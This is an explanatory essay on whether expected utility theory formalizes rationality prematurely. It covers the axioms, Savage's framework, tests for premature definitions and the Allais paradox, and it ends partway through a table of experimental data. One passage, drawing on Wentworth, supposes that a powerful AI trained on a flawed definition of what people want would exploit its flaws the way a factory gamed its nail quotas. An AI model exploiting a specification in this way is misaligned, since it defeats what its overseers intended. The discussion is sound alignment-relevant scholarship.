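# Is expected utility theory a premature formalization of rationality?

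## Expected utility theory and the concept it formalizes

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. The agent (a person, a firm, possibly a machine) gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent wants it. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products, then takes the option with the highest total. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals, still describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns finding means to one's ends, whatever they are. The entry also lists four sources of trouble for the theory: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

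A formalization is premature if people fix a definition before they understand the concept well enough, so that later work has to revise the concept itself rather than add detail. To judge whether this happened with expected utility theory, readers need some familiarity with the formula, the axioms behind it, and the different claims people make for it.

### Two walkers and an umbrella

Take a walker who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the entry on expected utility itself. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0 for her, staying dry with an umbrella to lug around has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Write p(o) for the probability of an outcome if she picks a given option, and u(o) for its utility. The expected utility of the option is

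EU = p(o₁)·u(o₁) + p(o₂)·u(o₂) + … + p(oₙ)·u(oₙ)

With the umbrella she stays dry and encumbered whatever the weather, so the total is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Without it the total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take the umbrella.

A second walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but with utilities of 2, 4 and 8. For him, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he should leave it at home. This is the opposite of the advice for the first walker, even though both have the same ranking and the same forecast. The gaps between utilities must therefore mean something, and much of the theory's history is an attempt to work out what they mean.

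Early writers on chance avoided the problem by counting money. In his 1654 correspondence with Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, Blaise Pascal gave each gambler the average payoff of his position, as Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*. Daniel Bernoulli departed from that rule in 1738 in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with even chances of 20,000 ducats and nothing. The average payoff is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000 and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. He proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what one already owns, which makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth. On that assumption, the ticket is worth about 1,300 ducats to a man who owns 100 and about 9,500 to a man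 who owns 100,000.

Bernoulli's assumption also gave a finite value to a coin game that his cousin Nicolas had posed. The game pays one ducat if heads first comes up on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Every possible toss adds half a ducat to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, though any reasonable person would gladly sell the chance to play for twenty ducats. Bernoulli calculated that the game is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten, and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

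Bernoulli assumed that utilities have sizes, but by the early twentieth century economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted this. When someone picks tea over coffee, a choice like this shows that they want tea more, but not how much more. If such choices are the only evidence, nothing distinguishes the two walkers, and the advice to maximize expected utility depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits Frank Ramsey in 1926 and, with a simpler version, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 with solving this problem by looking at choices between gambles.

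A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the first walker can either stay dry with the umbrella for certain or take a lottery between free hands and a soaking. She is indifferent when the chance of free hands is one-half, because her utility of 5 for staying dry with the umbrella is halfway from 0 to 10. The second walker's 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8, so he is indifferent at a one-third chance. The walkers differ only in this threshold. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of free hands, which is too low for her and good enough for him. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not.

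### Four axioms and a theorem

The method works only for agents whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions, which von Neumann and Morgenstern identified. These conditions are now usually stated as four axioms.

*Completeness* requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to satisfy with tea and coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder pair, in which either two more people become literate or two more people reach the age of sixty. If preference is defined as whatever a person would choose, as some economists define it, completeness holds automatically, since a person who must choose will choose something. If a preference is instead a judgment that one option is better, a person may have no such judgment, and many philosophers deny that rationality demands one. Most decision theorists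 follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the agent be able to fill the gaps without violating the other axioms.

*Transitivity* requires that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. For example, a commuter who likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as driving, must like the train at least as much as driving.

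*Continuity* requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some mixture is worse. Let A be gaining $10, B staying as you are, and C death. Many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the tiny chance of being killed, though they say that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10.

*Independence* requires that a preference between two lotteries should not change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Suppose you prefer an Italian dinner to a Thai one, and a friend proposes a coin toss in which tails means you both stay at home. You should then want heads to mean Italian. In symbols, if A is at least as good as B, then for any C and any probability p, a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one giving B with probability p and C otherwise. The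 rationale is that only one outcome will happen, so the possibility of staying at home cannot make the Italian dinner any worse. Of the axioms, independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. They also proved that u is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Results of this form are called representation theorems.

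The first walker's numbers give the idea of the proof. Consider a lottery with a 0.2 chance of free hands, a 0.5 chance of carrying the umbrella and a 0.3 chance of getting wet. By continuity, together with the other axioms, there is one mixture of the best and worst outcomes that she finds exactly as good as carrying the umbrella, and for her it is the even one. Independence allows her to swap that mixture in for the umbrella without making the whole lottery better or worse. She now has a 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 chance of free hands and a 0.55 chance of a soaking. Any lottery over these outcomes boils down in the same way to a single chance of the best one, and she prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance. Multiply 0.45 by 10 and the result is 4.5, the lottery's expected utility. (The argument also needs her to treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the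 same overall probabilities. Some textbooks list this as a fifth axiom, and others build it into the definition of a lottery.)

Since probabilities enter only as weights, any caution about money has to show up in the utilities, and this matters for nearly every later dispute. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a cautious person takes £100 for certain over a lottery with a 20% chance of £1,000 and an 80% chance of nothing, though the lottery pays £200 on average. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities 0, 1 and 4, the choice fits the theory, because the lottery's expected utility is 0.8 and the certain £100 has a utility of 1. But these utilities explain her choice by saying that extra money means less to her the more she has, and someone might value every pound equally and still dislike risk.

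### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem contains no trades, prices or opponents. If an agent breaks an axiom, no utility function represents its preferences in the required way, but it doesn't follow that the agent will lose anything. Showing that it will end up paying for something it could have kept for free requires extra premises about the offers it meets and how it plans ahead. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* tries to supply them.

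The theorem also doesn't describe how the agent thinks. A person whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if she were maximizing a sum, but she may never have calculated one. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* makes the same point about belief and desire, noting that the theory requires only that an observer can represent the agent as having exact numbers in her head, not that she actually has them. The same preferences also fit a description on which the agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability and the agent maximizes something other than expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems therefore cannot explain what beliefs and utilities are or justify the rule of maximizing expected utility, the two jobs philosophers have given them.

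The conclusion that rational agents maximize expected utility requires two further premises that can't be proved mathematically. The first is that the axioms are requirements of rationality, and the second is that the function the theorem produces is the agent's real utility function. The well-known counterexamples challenge the first premise.

### Savage and unknown probabilities

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as they are in bets on a fair roulette wheel. A mountaineer wondering whether the weather will hold has statistics at best, and has to decide how far to trust them. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), showed how to apply expected utility theory without given probabilities.

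Savage started from states of the world, which the agent cannot control, and outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act is anything that assigns an outcome to every state. In his example, as Buchak retells it, a cook has to decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelet. If the egg is good, breaking it leads to a six-egg omelet, and if it is rotten, to no omelet. Savage's only data are the agent's preferences among such acts.

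An agent's preferences among bets reveal her probabilities. Suppose she can choose between a prize if it rains tomorrow and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If she prefers to bet on rain when 59 of the balls are red, and on the urn when 61 are, her probability for rain lies between 0.59 and 0.61. Savage defined one event as more likely than another for an agent if she would rather stake a prize on it, and one of his axioms guarantees that events can be divided finely enough to measure her probabilities. He proved that if her preferences satisfy all six of his axioms, she ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

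Under the sure-thing principle, which plays the role of the independence axiom, states in which two acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. Suppose you are buying a ticket for a football match that will be cancelled if it rains.

| Act | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| f | seat on the halfway line | evening at home |
| g | seat behind the goal | evening at home |
| f′ | seat on the halfway line | trip to the cinema |
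| g′ | seat behind the goal | trip to the cinema |

If you prefer f to g, you should prefer f′ to g′. What you would do in the rain is the same within each pair, so it should not affect which you prefer.

The sure-thing principle rests on the same intuition as independence. But independence is about mixing lotteries in stated proportions, so it applies only where there are probabilities to state. The sure-thing principle is stated in terms of events alone, so an agent with no idea how likely rain is can still obey or violate it. Savage needed the principle to derive probabilities from preferences. Suppose rain, snow and fog are mutually exclusive. If rain is more likely than snow, then "rain or fog" should be more likely than "snow or fog". This holds for Savage's agent because bets on the two pay the same in fog, so fog doesn't affect the choice between them. Someone who violates the principle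 may therefore have preferences that match no probabilities, as in Daniel Ellsberg's counterexample.

Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that brings total bliss to everyone even in the state where a meteor has wiped out humanity. The sure-thing principle is also reasonable only when the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the states. For example, a smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "I live to eighty" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. Whoever sets up the decision problem must therefore already know which events the agent regards as independent of her acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious problem for a method meant to discover the agent's beliefs. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version avoids both problems by letting probabilities depend on acts, but an agent's preferences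 then no longer determine a unique probability function.

### Which concept, and which claim

It is not entirely clear which concept expected utility theory was meant to formalize. Buchak finds two candidates. The first is taking the means to one's ends. When outcomes are certain, this means picking the act that leads to what one wants most. Under uncertainty no act is sure to lead there, so "choose what does best on average, by your own lights" is a substantive answer to an open question and does not follow from the meaning of the words. The second candidate is consistency, with the axioms governing preferences as logic governs beliefs. Buchak thinks the two are related but does not treat their equivalence as obvious. Blume and Easley (2007) remark in *Rationality* that no two economists define the word the same way, and they describe a profession that officially treats rationality as mere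 consistency of choice but explains markets by what people believe and want.

Writers have been similarly loose about whether the theory is meant to evaluate people's choices or describe them. Bernoulli wrote that anyone who stakes part of his fortune on a fair game acts irrationally, and a few pages later that his own propositions agree perfectly with experience. Savage's 1948 and 1952 papers with Milton Friedman were about how people do choose, whereas his 1954 book was about how they should.

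At least three claims need separating. The descriptive claim is that human beings in fact choose in line with expected utility. The normative claim is that rationality requires them to. The predictive claim, as it matters for artificial intelligence, is that sufficiently capable agents will choose this way, whatever ordinary people do. Coherence arguments make the predictive claim. They hold that advanced AI agents will act as if maximizing expected utility, because agents that do not are open to dominated strategies, meaning courses of action that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. (Economists also speak of a predictive use of the theory, but they usually mean that it forecasts human choices correctly even if nobody does the sums, which is closer to the descriptive claim.)

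Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. Experimental subjects who violate independence are evidence against the descriptive claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real situations. But these failures do not settle what people ought to do, just as pupils' mistakes in addition do not cast doubt on the rules of addition. They also do not settle what a more capable agent would do, since it might not share the human habits that cause the violations. Conversely, even if there were a convincing proof that rationality permits violations of independence, most people might still obey the axiom.

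The step from the normative claim to the predictive one is the easiest to take without noticing. Blume and Easley complain that economics textbooks defend transitivity as a fact about consumers by pointing out that intransitive consumers could be exploited, and they call a descriptive theory with no other support "not science, but metaphysics". They prefer a claim about financial markets: traders with incoherent beliefs lose money, and so either leave the market or become too few to move prices. Market data could show that claim to be false. It also describes a process that removes agents who break the rules, and a prediction about capable agents needs a process like this. Such a process might operate even if rationality didn't require obeying the axioms, for instance if markets happened to reward it, and might be missing even if rationality did require it.

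The three claims are connected, though. Arguments about what rationality requires rely on judgments about particular cases, so when people violate an axiom and stand by their choice after careful thought, that is some evidence against the normative claim as well as the descriptive one. In the predictive claim, "capable" sometimes means "rational according to the axioms", which makes the prediction true by definition and impossible to test by observing actual machines.

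## What makes a formalization premature, and how to test for it

A theory can give wrong answers even when its concepts are sound. Astronomers who held that the planets move in circles had a false theory, but correcting it didn't require anyone to rethink what a circle is. A physicist who ignores friction when calculating how fast a sledge will slide down a hill also gets a wrong answer, but she knows what she has left out and can add a term for it. Her calculation is an idealization, and a useful one when friction is small.

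When a premature formalization gives a bad answer, people have to change the definition itself, because changing a claim or adding a term doesn't fix the problem. The formalization may still have been right about most cases and led to a lot of good work.

The difference is harder to see in a theory of what people ought to choose, because the evidence is mostly judgments about cases and principles rather than observations. Suppose someone rejects a choice that expected utility theory recommends. A defender may answer that the theory is an idealization, meant for agents with unlimited time to think. That answer is good if the person would accept the recommendation given more time, because one could then extend the theory to account for the time that thinking takes. If the person would still reject it with unlimited time, lack of time doesn't explain the rejection.

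Precision is not evidence that a definition is mature. *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* (2010), a blog post, gives the example of calling a prime p "special" if p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime. This definition is precise, but 3 is the only special prime, because one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3. Antos (2024) argues in *Defectiveness of formal concepts* that a concept with perfectly sharp boundaries can still be defective, for instance when two definitions of it agree in one mathematical setting but disagree in another.

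### What a definition should do

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of an inexact concept by an exact one *explication*, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he set four requirements for it. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant helping people state many general laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

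Carnap cared much more about fruitfulness than about similarity. His example was the word "fish", which in everyday speech once covered whales and many other aquatic animals. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because they could state more laws about the new class than about everything that swims. By this standard, expected utility theory is not at fault merely because it forbids some choices that people ordinarily call reasonable, since the theory may capture something that ordinary usage misses.

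But this makes mistakes hard to detect. Dutilh Novaes, in *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization*, points out that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension. A formalization is useful partly because it reveals things that nobody could see in the informal concept, and the more it reveals, the less it resembles that concept. So when a definition disagrees with ordinary judgment, the disagreement may be a discovery or an error, and Carnap's requirements don't settle which. The logician Alfred Tarski partly solved this problem for his own theory of truth by stating a condition that any definition would have to meet: it must imply that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence of the language. The corresponding conditions for rational choice are much less clear, since the obvious candidates are the axioms, which are in dispute.

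Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, studied what mathematicians do when counterexamples turn up. His case is Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Lakatos presents the history as a classroom dialogue. One pupil proposes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives a total of 4. Another, Delta, replies that this isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. The first pupil then joins two pyramids at one corner, which makes a connected surface with a total of 3, and Delta adds a clause to exclude it. A picture frame gives 0, and Delta adds another clause. At one point, an exasperated pupil suggests simply defining a polyhedron as something for which the formula holds. Lakatos found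 that a mathematician, R. Baltzer, had proposed something close to this in 1860.

Lakatos calls Delta's method *monster-barring*. Euler's formula started as a bold guess about all polyhedra, but after enough new clauses it amounts to little more than the claim that the formula holds for the polyhedra that satisfy it. The method is tempting because each clause looks like a clarification of what everyone had meant all along.

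The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Why Agent Foundations?*, wants definitions that not only fit familiar cases but still work when someone is trying hard to exploit them. In a story he retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and got tiny useless nails. When they rewarded weight instead, they got nails like lumps of steel. Both measures had been reasonable guides to useful output until the factory had a reason to look for cases where they weren't. Wentworth worries that a powerful AI trained on a flawed definition of what people want would find the flaws in the same way. He thinks some definitions can withstand this pressure, and he would test one by trying to show, through proofs and experiments, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

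Not every concept needs to meet such a strict demand. A definition of "chair" can be useful even if someone who looked hard enough could find a stool that it misclassifies. The demand suits expected utility theory better, because the theory is about agents that look for the best option they can find.

### Five tests

The five tests below combine these writers' ideas with a few additions. None of the writers set out a checklist for premature formalization, and someone else might divide the tests differently.

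The *reflection test* is whether counterexamples survive careful thought. A definition passes if people who understand both the case and the reasons for the definition withdraw their objection. For example, many students deny that 0.999… equals 1, but change their minds when they try to name a number between the two. A definition fails if informed people keep objecting and can explain what it overlooks. The failure is a false alarm if the objection persists because of something other than the concept, as when two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. A pass can also be misleading, because people who have worked with a theory for years may have learned to ignore a sound objection.

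A definition or theorem fails the *repair test* if its repairs multiply and meet counterexamples of their own. It passes if it needs no repair, or if one repair is enough and explains why the trouble arose. Delta's definition fails badly. He writes each clause only to exclude the latest counterexample, and a plain cylinder, whose total is 1, then meets every condition he has set so far.

Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, describes a repair of this better kind. Cauchy claimed to prove that whenever a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is also continuous. Abel pointed to the series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …, whose finite sums are continuous but whose infinite sum has jumps. He then restricted the theorem to power series, which are sums of powers of x. This was safe, but it left out many functions for which the theorem is true. Seidel went back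 to Cauchy's proof and found the missing assumption, now called uniform convergence, which roughly means that the sequence gets close to its limit at every point by the same stage. Adding this condition excluded the counterexamples and showed where the proof had gone wrong.

A formalization can also collect many amendments without being premature, since good theories are extended too. Solids like the picture frame led mathematicians to generalize Euler's formula so that each tunnel through a solid lowers the total by 2. The general version covers more solids than the original and gives us information about the ones Delta wanted to exclude. Currie doubts that any general rule separates worthwhile extensions of a concept from pointless ones, so applying the repair test requires judging what the repairs achieve.

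The *description test* is whether a formalism's verdicts depend on choices of description that it leaves open. For example, one rule gives equal probability to equal ranges of possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and you know nothing else about them. By the rule, the chance that a cube's side is at most 1 centimetre is one-half. But the rule can also be applied to the cubes' volumes, which range up to 8 cubic centimetres. A cube's side is at most 1 centimetre exactly when its volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre, so the chance is now one-eighth. The rule fails the test because it gives two answers to the same question and no way to choose between them. This is also the kind of weakness that worries Wentworth, because anyone who wants a particular answer can pick the description that produces it.

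A definition passes the description test if it gives the same answers whenever the facts are the same, or if it comes with a principled way to pick the right description. Different answers don't show that the definition fails if the two descriptions are used to answer different questions. For example, the count for the same drawer is ten if you count socks and five if you count pairs. Different answers also don't show a failure if one description leaves out a relevant fact.

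The *content test* is whether defenders can save the theory only by making it rule out less. A theory passes if, after the rescue, they can still name something that would count against it. It fails if they could accommodate any case, as they could by defining polyhedra to be the solids that satisfy Euler's formula. Yet mathematicians did come to call some polyhedra "Eulerian" solely because V − E + F = 2, and *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) notes that this class was worth having. It consists of the polyhedra that you could deform into a sphere if they were made of rubber. So the test gives a false alarm when a definition seems empty but someone can find an independent description of the same things.

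A definition passes the *convergence test* if independent arguments lead to it and it proves fruitful in Carnap's sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how mathematicians tried to define a random infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. They first defined it as one that passes every statistical test of randomness. No sequence does, because every sequence fails the test of not being that very sequence. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf required a random sequence to pass only the tests that a computer program could carry out. His definition turned out to be equivalent to others that start from quite different ideas. On one, a sequence is random if no gambler can profit from betting on it, and on another, it is random if no program can produce an opening stretch of it much longer than the program itself.

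A definition fails the convergence test if arguments from different starting points reach different conclusions, or if they agree only because they share the assumption in dispute. Failing the test doesn't show that the definition is premature if one word covers several good concepts. For example, the interval from 0 to 2 is twice as long as the interval from 0 to 1, yet the numbers in them can be paired off one to one, and neither notion of size is mistaken. Agreement can also mislead because, as Antos warns, definitions that coincide in every case so far may differ in a new setting.

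No single test result is decisive. A theory that fails only the reflection test may just be false, and one that fails only the description test may need a rule for choosing descriptions. The case for prematurity is strongest when objections survive reflection and repairs to the theory either multiply or leave it with little content, because then people have tried the usual remedies without success. The best evidence against prematurity is convergence, since several groups that misunderstood a concept in unrelated ways would be unlikely to arrive at the same definition.

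### Three cases

The tests should at least give sensible results for definitions whose fate is known.

**Computability.** In 1936 Alan Turing defined a computable function as one that an idealized machine could calculate by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape, following a finite list of rules. Alonzo Church had already proposed a definition based on a notation for building up functions, and Kurt Gödel, developing an idea of Jacques Herbrand's, had used systems of equations. All three definitions pick out exactly the same functions, so computability clearly passes the convergence test. Nobody has found a generally accepted counterexample, meaning a function that a person could calculate by mechanical rules but a Turing machine could not. Writing numbers in binary instead of decimal doesn't change which functions are computable, because a machine can convert one into the other. The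 essay *Agent foundations* treats this definition as a model for the study of agents because it captured the phenomenon people wanted to engineer.

Turing's definition of computability is an idealization because it sets no time limit. Under it, a function is computable even if calculating it would take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists who cared about speed added limits on time and memory without changing the definition.

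**Continuity.** Informally, a function is continuous if you could draw its graph without lifting the pen. The modern definition dates from the nineteenth century. It counts a function as continuous at a point if you can keep the output as close as you like to its value there by keeping the input close enough to that point. Some functions that are continuous everywhere by this definition have no slope anywhere, so their graphs are jagged at every scale and nobody could draw them. Charles Hermite wrote in 1893 that he turned in horror from this "lamentable plague", and Henri Poincaré complained that people invented such functions only to show that their fathers had reasoned badly. Lakatos cites both men as examples of the urge to bar monsters.

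Mathematicians kept the definition of continuity and gave up the expectation that continuous functions have a slope almost everywhere, though they could have added a clause requiring it. The expectation had come from the curves people were used to drawing, and a function can lack slopes without having any jumps, so the objection to the definition failed on reflection. Seidel also left the definition alone when he repaired Cauchy's theorem. Continuous functions without slopes later proved useful. In the standard mathematical model of Brownian motion, the jittering of a speck of pollen in water, the speck's path is continuous but has no slope at any moment.

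The convergence test gives a more mixed result. For functions on the number line, the definition is equivalent to saying that a function is continuous if it preserves the limits of sequences. The two definitions are not equivalent in some of the more abstract spaces that topologists study. But topologists know which spaces these are and say which definition they mean, so the difference has added detail to the concept without overturning it.

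**Zero correlation.** In Wentworth's example, engineers are building a secure device that leaks a faint radio signal. They want the leak to carry no information about the signals inside, and they take "no information" to mean zero correlation. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the leak Y be X squared. The average of X is 0, and so is the average of X times Y, because X times Y is X cubed, which equals X for these three values. The correlation is therefore 0. But Y is 0 exactly when X is 0, so an eavesdropper who picks up Y learns whether X is 0.

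Claude Shannon's *mutual information* measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average, in bits. Before the eavesdropper listens, her uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If Y is 0, which happens a third of the time, no uncertainty remains. If Y is 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, X is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and 1 bit remains. So

I(X;Y) = 1.585 − (⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 1) ≈ 0.92 bits

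Zero correlation fails the reflection test as a definition of "no information", because nobody who follows the example could still think the leak is harmless. The obvious repair is to require zero correlation between X squared and Y as well, but the leak might then follow some other function of X, and the engineers would need another clause. They would stop needing new clauses only once they required zero correlation between every function of X and every function of Y, which in effect replaces their definition with zero mutual information.

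The definition also fails the description test. The choice of which number stands for which internal signal is arbitrary. If we relabel −1 as 0 and 0 as 2, and leave 1 as it is, the correlation with Y goes from 0 to about −0.87, though the eavesdropper learns exactly what she learned before. The mutual information is 0.92 bits under any labelling. A defender could insist that "information" means whatever a straight-line relationship can predict, but then the engineers' guarantee wouldn't protect their messages.

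Even so, statisticians have found correlation very useful for more than a century, and when variables jointly follow a bell curve, zero correlation does mean that neither carries any information about the other. A formalization's success in one range of cases is therefore weak evidence about how well it works outside that range.

Mutual information also has limits. Engineers can't confirm from a finite number of measurements that it is exactly zero, though any equally strict definition would have the same problem. More importantly, as Finzi and colleagues point out, Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. If you encrypt a long message with a short key, the result can share a great deal of information with the message in Shannon's sense, even if no existing computer could extract it. Finzi and colleagues define a different quantity for what an observer with limited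 computing power can learn. Zero mutual information still guarantees secrecy against every eavesdropper, which zero correlation does not, but it is stricter than most working encryption needs.

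## The Allais counterexample and whether it survives reflection

Allais's counterexample to independence, which he thought up in 1952, consists of two choices. The sums are in millions of francs.

| First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|
| A: 100 for certain | C: an 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing |
| B: a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing | D: a 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing |

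Many people choose A and D. A guarantees them a fortune, which B would put at risk. In the second choice they will probably get nothing either way, so they may as well try for the larger prize. Each choice seems reasonable, but nobody who strictly prefers A to B and D to C can be maximizing expected utility.

### Why no utility function fits

If the theory is right, preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0)

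Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides gives

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0)

Preferring D to C means that

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides gives

0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100)

This contradicts the result for A and B, whatever numbers we put in for the utilities.

Caution about money can't reconcile choosing both A and D with expected utility theory. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so let u(0) be 0 and u(500) be 1. Choosing A then requires u(100) to be above 10/11, or about 0.91, while choosing D requires it to be below 10/11. A cautious person whose u(100) is 0.95 should choose A and C, and a bolder one whose u(100) is 0.8 should choose B and D.

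The contradiction counts against the theory as a whole, and Mongin points out in *The Allais paradox* that blaming independence takes a further argument. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. An 11% chance of playing L is the same as a 10% chance of 500 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the first choice, then, both options give an 89% chance of 100, and they differ only in whether the remaining 11% gives 100 or L. The second choice is the same, except that the shared 89% gives nothing. By independence, what the shared 89% gives shouldn't matter, so anyone who prefers 100 to L should choose A and C, and anyone who prefers L should choose B and D.

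Someone who denied that B is equivalent to a lottery with L as one of its prizes could choose A and D and still accept independence. Allais never stated that the two are equivalent, but Mongin notes that Allais described some people who choose A and D as familiar with the probability calculus. These people presumably choose A and D knowing how the percentages combine.

### Allais's reasons

Since about 1980, most decision theorists have treated the example as a finding about how people behave. Mongin argues that Allais meant it as a claim about how rational people choose. Allais said he was concerned with "the rational man" and not "the real man", and the title of his 1953 article refers to the rational man. He developed the example around the time of a 1952 conference on risk in Paris, where he and other French economists argued with Savage and Paul Samuelson. Mongin concludes from his study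 of the conference that they were mainly arguing about how people ought to choose.

Allais gave two related reasons for choosing A and D. First, a prudent person can reasonably attach special value to certainty. Second, the possible outcomes of a lottery can be *complementary*, meaning that the importance of one depends on the others, just as the value of a left shoe depends on having the right one. In B, a 1% chance of nothing spoils an otherwise guaranteed fortune. In D, the extra 1% only raises the chance of nothing from 89% to 90%. Allais remarked that the complementarity effect of this 1% is weak in the second choice (quoted from the French in Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*).

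Expected utility theory doesn't allow this. Moving 1% of the probability from 100 to nothing always lowers expected utility by 0.01 × (u(100) − u(0)), whatever else the lottery contains. Allais thought a rational person could mind this change more in the first choice than in the second.

### Savage's correction

Savage himself chose A and D when he first saw the problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he explains that he changed his mind by imagining that he was drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

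| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If the ticket is between 12 and 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets, A and C both pay 100 for certain, and B and D both give a 10-in-11 chance of 500. He decided he would want the 100, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He wrote that in reversing his preference he had corrected an error.

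The table also shows that choosing A and D violates Savage's sure-thing principle, since the numbered tickets serve as states of the world. Mongin complains that people at the conference constantly confused this principle with independence, and that Allais himself aimed the example at the sure-thing principle when independence was the proper target. The version with numbered tickets counts against both.

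Savage's argument depends on reading the table by columns, on the ground that only one ticket will come up. If you read it by rows, you can see that A is the only option without a zero, which you can't see from any single column. Comparing the options ticket by ticket assumes that such facts about whole rows don't matter, which Allais denied. So the table doesn't refute Allais, though it may persuade people who chose A and D without noticing what the two choices have in common.

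Allais's reason doesn't depend on regret, because a person can value being sure of a fortune before the draw without expecting to feel any worse after losing. If someone does expect regret, their choices may satisfy the axiom after all. Drawing ticket 1 might be worse after choosing B than after choosing D, because they would regret having given up a fortune, and the two zeros would then stand for different outcomes.

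### When people choose this way

Experimenters have tested these choices many times, along with a second example from Allais's article. In a well-known version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people choose first between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so the tendency to take the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000 is called the *common-ratio effect*. If a person maximizes expected utility and u(0) is 0, taking the sure $3,000 means u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25·u(3,000) > 0.2·u(4,000), so that person should also take the 25% chance of $3,000.

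The economists Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko collected the data from earlier experiments on both examples. Their paper *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022) gives the following counts.

| | Articles | Designs | Responses | Usual pattern | Neither pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais's two choices | 29 | 81 | 8,947 | 38 (47%) | 27 (33%) | 16 (20%) |
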